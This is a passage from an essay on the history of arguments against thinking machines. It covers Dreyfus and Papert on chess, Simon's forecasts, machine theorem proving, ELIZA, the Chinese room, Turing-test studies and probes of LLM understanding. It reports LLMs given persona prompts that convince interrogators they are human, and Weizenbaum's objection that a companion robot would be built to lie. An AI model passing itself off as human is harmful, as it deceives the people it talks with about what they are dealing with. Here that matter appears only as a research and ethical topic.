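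Dreyfus had also argued that draughts programs did better than chess programs because in draughts one can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves ahead. Papert took seven as a plausible average for the number of legal moves. At that average, looking twenty moves ahead means examining about 80,000 trillion positions, which would take a computer some 2,500 years for a single move at a million positions a second. Draughts programs therefore had to cut their search short too. Chess is much harder, with about thirty legal moves per position, but the difference is one of degree, and faster computers can reduce it. On the horse race, Papert pointed out that people also miss decisive facts, so Dreyfus was asking the machine to be superhuman.

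Papert's answer on stagnation is less convincing. He argued that a maturing field turns to technical problems whose importance outsiders cannot see, just as most aviation engineers no longer build whole aeroplanes. He may be right, but researchers in a stagnant field could offer the same excuse. Dreyfus had also described the computer chess of 1965 fairly. Ensmenger, a historian of computing, writes that few computers then could play anything resembling real chess.

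In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and the program won easily. An AI newsletter printed the game alongside Dreyfus's words, "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction. This was true of that sentence, but he had also written that the boundary was near. As Papert argued, if Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development, the boundary was not where Dreyfus had put it. If it did not count, the boundary lay beyond the ability of most human players, and researchers had little reason to worry about it.

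Dreyfus and Papert also quarrelled over ping-pong. Dreyfus thought a computer-controlled arm would be too slow to play it. Papert called this a routine engineering problem and mentioned that MIT's robot had already caught a ball. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 matches against people of varying skill.

But Papert misjudged where success would come from. He expected intelligence to rest on knowledge and on operations that one could define abstractly. Some "romantic" researchers hoped that intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organized themselves, and he described them as extremists. Today's neural networks start from random numbers and acquire their abilities in training, which is closer to the romantics' idea than to his. He was right, though, that an intelligent system would have to be very large.

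### Simon's forecasts and the chess championship

In his 1957 speech Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years, and all of them missed the date.

- **A computer will be the world chess champion unless the rules bar it.** This came true in substance in 1997, thirty years late.
- **A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem.** The earliest good candidate dates from 1996, 29 years late.
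- **A computer will write music that critics value highly.** This has no clear date, because it depends on the critics. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon took a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach.
- **Most theories in psychology will take the form of programs or of statements about programs.** This has not happened. Many psychologists adopted the vocabulary of information processing, but few of their theories are programs.

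For a long time, Dreyfus seemed to be right about chess. In 1968 the Scottish master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. Yet programs were already getting results without the insight that Dreyfus thought necessary. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* describes an endgame that an experienced player recognizes at once as a draw. The program Chess 4.8, playing Black, evaluated the position as lost but found every defensive move and drew. It did this by searching thoroughly, or counting out, without zeroing in.

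In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them by features that its designers, with help from grandmasters, had largely chosen themselves. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Blues for Deep Blue*, Dreyfus had said in his 1992 book that formidable chess computers would always remain science fiction. He had been less consistent in 1965, when he first called the limits of search in chess "only a practical objection" and a few pages later argued that they would eventually become a matter of principle.

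DeepMind's AlphaZero, announced in 2017, fits Dreyfus's account of human skill better than Deep Blue does. It began with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves, so the program can play better than Deep Blue while examining only tens of thousands of positions a second. This is much like zeroing in followed by counting out. Dreyfus described expert play well, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could not work that way.

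### Proving theorems

The early history of machine mathematics supports Taube's complaint about exaggeration, and Papert's account is the best evidence. At Dartmouth in 1956, Marvin Minsky wrote some rules for proving theorems in geometry and tried them by hand on a triangle ABC with AB equal to AC. The usual school proof requires drawing an extra line. Minsky's rules led him instead to compare the triangle with its own mirror image, ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at B and C are equal. According to Papert, people first said that "Minsky's rules suggested" a proof, then that a program had generated one, and finally that a computer had invented one. Dreyfus pointed out that the proof was at least as old as Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

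A better candidate for Simon's theorem came in 1996, when William McCune's program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1930s whether three particular equations were enough to define Boolean algebra, the logic behind Taube's index. EQP showed that they were, after searching for about eight days with hand-written methods. But mathematicians had posed the question, and few would rank it among the great problems.

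Learned models can find proofs too. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. People had first translated the problems into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Contest problems have known solutions, so these were not the kind of theorem Simon had in mind.

Checking a Lean proof is formalization in Taube's sense, because the checker applies explicit rules to symbols without understanding what a number is. Those rules do not determine which step to try next. AlphaProof had learned to choose steps by practicing on other problems. Taube rightly drew the same distinction in chess, between the rules of the game and learning to play it, but he wrongly thought that a computer could manage only the formal part.

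Dreyfus had said that proving theorems in undecidable areas of mathematics needs intuition. An area is undecidable if no single procedure can settle every statement in it. That does not stop a program from proving a particular theorem, and as Papert observed, people have no such procedure either. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994, so no machine can now be the first to do it. If a machine had proved it before Wiles, Armer's discussant could still have asked for something harder. Papert called the habit of always demanding one more line of proof "modus post ponens".

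### The wrong machines?

A defender of Taube and Dreyfus can reply that they were attacking hand-written rules, and that many of the later successes came from learned models, which are a different kind of machine. This defense fails for chess, because Deep Blue won without being a learned model. In other areas it holds for only some of their claims.

It makes most of what Dreyfus wrote about GPS defensible. Someone did have to structure each problem before the search began, and nobody has found a way to write down all the structuring that people do. It also fits his 1965 remark that a computer could translate only if its programmers enabled it "to learn about the world". But two pages later he ruled out the method that worked, writing that "an appeal to learning cannot be used to bypass the problems" of language.

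Dreyfus's statements about hardware have held up less well. He quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon's hope for a computer "whose natural operation is in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities", and took it to mean that digital machines would be inadequate. Neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well, and they run on digital chips. Rapaport makes the same point against a more recent argument of this kind in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, which argues that the failure of current theories does not prove that there could be no others.

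This defence works less well for Taube. His remark about unfamiliar chessmen was true of every chess program in 1960 but is false of machines in general. His complaint about GPS stands without the defence, because later successes with other methods did not make that program a general problem solver. But the defence does not cover his conclusion that machines could not learn, because he did not limit it to one method, and Rosenblatt's perceptron already existed when he published it.

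## Understanding language: Taube, Weizenbaum and Searle

Taube's deepest objection to thinking machines concerned whether a machine that handles words grasps what they mean. This is harder to observe than a win at chess, which anyone can check.

### "This stone is grey"

Taube set out his theory of meaning near the end of his book, in a passage that Bardi quotes. His example is the sentence "this stone is grey". A logician might write it as G(*s*), with *s* for the stone and G for "is grey", and then ask only whether it is true. Taube thought this left out most of the meaning. Someone looking at the stone sees grey as opposed to the white, black or brown it might have been, and for Taube those absent colours are part of what the sentence means. He wrote that the meaning is "infused with the negative prehensions of what the stone is not". "Prehension" is the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's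 word for how an experience takes account of something, and a negative prehension excludes something.

Taube made two claims here that are easily confused. The first is that meaning is a continuum, so no number or logical unit can capture it. The second is that experience is "an affair of feeling and not logic". Logicians abstract a few formal relations from experience, and Taube thought the "basic error of formalism" was to mistake that abstraction for the whole.

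Taube was right that G(*s*) leaves a lot out. But a railway map leaves out the hills, and passengers can still use it to find the right station. Taube needed a further argument to show that a machine working with abstractions must misuse the word "grey".

LLMs go a long way towards answering the claim about structure with the lists of numbers they use for words. Researchers often measure how alike two such lists, *a* and *b*, are by the cosine of the angle between them:

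cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Representing words as lists of numbers makes similarity of meaning a matter of degree. For example, with the invented lists (0.8, 0.6) for "grey", (0.6, 0.8) for "silver" and (−0.6, 0.8) for "Tuesday", "grey" has a similarity of 0.96 to "silver" and 0 to "Tuesday".

Even the absent colours have a rough counterpart. After the words "this stone is", the model gives every word *w* in its vocabulary a score *s*(*w*) and converts the scores into probabilities:

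P(grey) = exp(*s*(grey)) / Σ exp(*s*(*w*))

The sum covers every word the model might have produced, so "grey" can become more probable only if other words become less probable. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so they do not form a true continuum, but people cannot tell infinitely many greys apart either.

None of this addresses Taube's claim that meaning depends on feeling. The model's numbers for "grey" come largely from sentences by people who have seen grey things, and a model that also takes in photographs receives the colour as more numbers. But Taube gives little argument for his claim in the passage. Someone blind from birth can know that grey lies between black and white and that elephants are grey, and can use the word correctly, so a word can have meaning for a person who has never had the matching sensation. Blind people have other experiences, though, so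 this does not show that words could have meaning for something that feels nothing.

### ELIZA and what computers ought not to do

In 1966 Weizenbaum, then at MIT, published a program called ELIZA that conversed by typed messages. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who turns the patient's remarks, such as "It seems that you hate me", into questions.

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords on its list and finds "you".
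2. It tries the templates stored under that keyword. One fits any sentence with some words, then "you", then more words, then "me". The program splits the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. It takes the third piece, "hate", and inserts it into the gap in a ready-made reply, "What makes you think I … you?"
4. It prints "What makes you think I hate you?"

With that rule alone, the program would turn "I asked you to phone me" into "What makes you think I to phone you?" When it found no keyword, it could reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

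ELIZA, like the clerk with Taube's index, did not need to know what hatred is, but people still confided in it. Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. A group of psychiatrists imagined a computer system that could handle several hundred patients an hour.

This alarmed Weizenbaum, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He accepted that artificial intelligence might be possible. John McCarthy, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth conference, had asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought that computers should not do some tasks, whether or not they can.

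He had two reasons, and they differ in strength. The first is that computers do not share a human life and so lack the wisdom and compassion that such decisions need. A better machine might weaken this reason, because it depends on what machines lack. The second is that some tasks consist partly in one person's respect for another, so handing them to a machine wrongs the person who is owed that respect. A defendant may have a right to face a judge who could also stand in the dock, however good a machine's verdicts are.

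Keeping the machine out also harms someone if a program would pass fairer sentences, or if a patient's only alternative is no therapist at all. Weizenbaum partly answered this in his 1983 review of *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. Edward Feigenbaum and McCorduck, the historian who had called Taube an extremist, had written the book to promote a new generation of intelligent computers. Weizenbaum argued that if patients prefer computers to doctors, we should first find out what is wrong with their dealings with doctors. This is sensible advice for a health service, but it does little for someone who needs treatment this week. His objection to the book's robot companion was stronger. The robot would listen to old people's stories and "mean it", and Weizenbaum objected that its makers would be programming it to lie.

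Once a machine does a task, Taube's claim that machines cannot do it is refuted, while Weizenbaum's claim that they ought not to do it becomes more pressing, because people must then decide whether to use the machine. Weizenbaum did not always separate the two kinds of claim. In the same review he called the prospects for machines with "judgment" and "understanding", in the usual sense of those words, "very dim". This is a forecast like Taube's, and a reader can reject it and still accept the moral argument.

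### The Chinese room

Searle conceded more to machines than Taube or Weizenbaum did. In his 1980 thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. Slips of paper with Chinese characters come in, and the person looks up their shapes in an English rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. To Chinese speakers outside, the answers read like a native speaker's, but the person inside understands neither the slips that come in nor the answers that go out.

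Searle was aiming at programs by Roger Schank of Yale that answered questions about short stories. Told that a man stormed out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, such a program could answer that he had not eaten it. Searle later set out his argument in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their form alone (syntax).
2. To understand a language, one must attach meanings to its symbols (semantics).
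3. Handling symbols by their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The room is there to support the third step, since the person has everything the program has and still does not understand.

The argument applies to an LLM as much as to ELIZA. The rulebook could list a trained model's numbers, and the person could do the arithmetic by hand. A model with 100 billion numbers needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word, so at one a second a single word would take more than 6,000 years. Searle's claim is therefore about computers, not hand-written rules. He accepted that machines can think, because he regarded the brain as a machine, but he denied that running the right program is enough to make a machine think.

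The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that the whole system of person, rulebook and paper understands Chinese even though the person does not, just as a brain understands English though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rulebook and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside the person, and still not understand Chinese. But this settles only what the person understands. The dispute is over whether the memorized program amounts to a second understander in the same head. The 6,000 years also matter, because readers of the story may picture someone shuffling a few slips of paper, and intuitions about that may be a poor guide to such a vast process. Searle's defenders can reply that adding more steps does not explain where meaning would come from.

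The robot reply puts the computer in a robot with cameras and arms, so that its symbol for "hamburger" is connected to real hamburgers. Searle pointed out that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined the room inside the robot. The person in the room receives the cameras' signals as more symbols, and some of the symbols the person sends out move the arms, but the person doesn't know either of these things. A critic can again say that the person is the wrong place to look for understanding, since the connection to hamburgers runs through the whole robot.

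Rapaport (2017) disputes the third step, arguing that semantics is "nothing but syntax". He uses "syntax" broadly to mean all the relations among signs, including those between a system's signs for words and the signs that come from its senses. A brain is in a similar position, because it receives nerve signals and not the hamburger itself. Searle's position is weakest where he claimed that brains have causal powers that programs lack, because he did not say what those powers are.

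Searle's Chinese room argument assumes a program that performs perfectly, so no chatbot's performance could refute it. A better chatbot only makes his scenario more realistic. Chatbots' blunders don't support the argument either, though some people cite them as evidence for it. To refute the argument, one has to attack a premise, as Rapaport does.

Taube reasoned that machines cannot grasp meaning and therefore will not translate. Searle avoided the risk of making such a prediction. Now that machines do translate, anyone who wants to keep part of Taube's view has to accept either that good translation does not require understanding, as Searle would say, or that some computers understand.

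### What the Turing test measures

Experiments can help with that choice if "understanding" means the ability to use concepts correctly. The oldest proposal is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and must decide which is which. *Who are you?* (2026) notes that the figure often quoted as the pass mark, 70 per cent correct identifications after five minutes, was Turing's prediction for about the year 2000 and not the criterion.

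Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online, and analysed 1,023 rounds of up to five minutes. Some models received a "persona" prompt telling them to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Others were told little more than to convince the interrogator they were human. A further experiment with 205 people used fifteen-minute rounds. The table shows how often interrogators picked the model as the human; 50 per cent means they could not tell the two apart.

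| Model | 5 minutes, persona | 5 minutes, no persona | 15 minutes, persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | – |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | – | 21% | – |

The models with a persona passed, and GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the humans did. But this is weak evidence of understanding. In the shorter rounds, interrogators picked ELIZA as the human 23 per cent of the time, about as often as GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o could discuss almost any subject and ELIZA could only rearrange what people typed. Some chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. Only 12 per cent of games included questions testing knowledge or reasoning, and a witness's ignorance was one of the better clues that it was human. Jones and Bergen suggest that the game measures humanlikeness, which is now different from intelligence.

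Later results vary with the setting. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 17 correct final verdicts, 16 wrong and 3 undecided in a Finnish version with 36 games. Speech was harder to imitate; in *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges judged the best system to be human 37.8 per cent of the time in English, compared with 86.7 per cent for real speakers.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces much of the test's poor reputation to Weizenbaum, who called ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test". Weizenbaum wanted to see whether a simple script would fool people, whereas Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse. Turing compared rigging the machine's education to hiding a man inside it. On this reading, the important discovery is that a machine can master language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules.

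That is a good defence of Turing, but it makes the pass rates harder to interpret, because a persona prompt looks rather like the coaching he wanted to exclude. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions. GPT-4.5 had already learned to converse, but the prompt gave it guidance on what would seem human, and its success rate halved without the prompt.

Another objection is that LLMs only repeat what they have memorized. If a speaker has 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, ten turns allow 10³⁰ different conversations, far too many to store. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) cites Stuart Shieber's estimate that a machine relying on memory alone could keep up a conversation for less than a minute, even if it had the information capacity of the known universe. So a model that talks sensibly for fifteen minutes must be doing more than looking up answers.

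### Correct definitions, wrong examples

A more direct test is to ask a model to explain a concept and then to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions will expose the mistake. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions such that any person who answers them all correctly will also judge every other example of the concept correctly. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but misjudges some other example.

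The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. Even after defining a concept correctly, they misclassified about 27 per cent of examples, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They also failed 40 per cent of the time when asked to produce or edit an example. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not.

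The study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes. This is convincing for the rhymes, but less so for the psychology questions, which asked whether posts on the website Reddit showed particular biases. Plenty of people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would disagree with an expert about whether a post shows it. The models are also old now, and their failures varied. When the researchers showed each model its own examples, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time and o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, less than 2 per cent. On another measure, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. The study does establish that a correct definition is much weaker evidence of understanding from a model than from a student.

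Newer models can still be uneven. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) tested models on puzzles that require them to infer a rule, such as one about what is above or below, and apply it to ten new cases. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, solved at least one case in 93 per cent of the puzzles and all ten in 23 per cent. Its average accuracy was a little over 60 per cent, so if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right in only about 1 per cent of puzzles. The model therefore seems to have grasped some rules firmly and others hardly at all.

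Researchers can also look inside a model. In 2025 a team at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the phrase "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. They built a stand-in for the network with units that often correspond to recognizable concepts. Much the same units for smallness and for opposites became active in all three languages and led to units for largeness. Separate units for each language then helped select the word. When the team replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave a word for small instead.

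The stand-in is only an approximation, and the team got a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, the experiment bears directly on Taube's premise about sameness of meaning, because training produced something that partly captures that sameness without anyone defining it for the model. ELIZA had nothing like it. In the practical sense, LLMs understand a great deal, though less reliably than their fluency suggests. Searle would reply that the shared units are just more symbols.

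### Feeling and life

A being can be conscious without understanding language, since a newborn baby presumably feels pain but understands no sentences. It is less clear whether something can understand language without being conscious. Searle mentions meaning but not feeling in the steps of his argument. Other writers have stretched the argument to cover both, as Azarian does in an article discussed in Conscious Entities' *No digital consciousness* (2016).

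In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) accepts that today's systems are arguably already intelligent in some ways, but thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In his earlier book *Being You*, he traced experience to the brain's role in keeping the body alive and described emotions as the way the brain perceives the body's condition. This view is close to Taube's "affair of feeling", but Seth does not infer from it that machines will fail at language.

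Two points support this view. Every being we are confident is conscious is alive, and a computer simulation of digestion does not digest anything. But all those beings also have brains that process information, so we cannot tell from them whether consciousness depends on life or on the processing. Seth acknowledges that others disagree. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks conscious machines may be possible before long, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks they already exist. Gonçalves's defence of Turing is compatible with Seth's view, because Gonçalves denies that passing the test shows that a machine can consciously deceive.

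Asking the machine does not help much, because LLMs learn from many descriptions of love, pain and the wind on one's face, and can produce more on request. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, questions about human experiences were among the least effective ways to tell the models from people.
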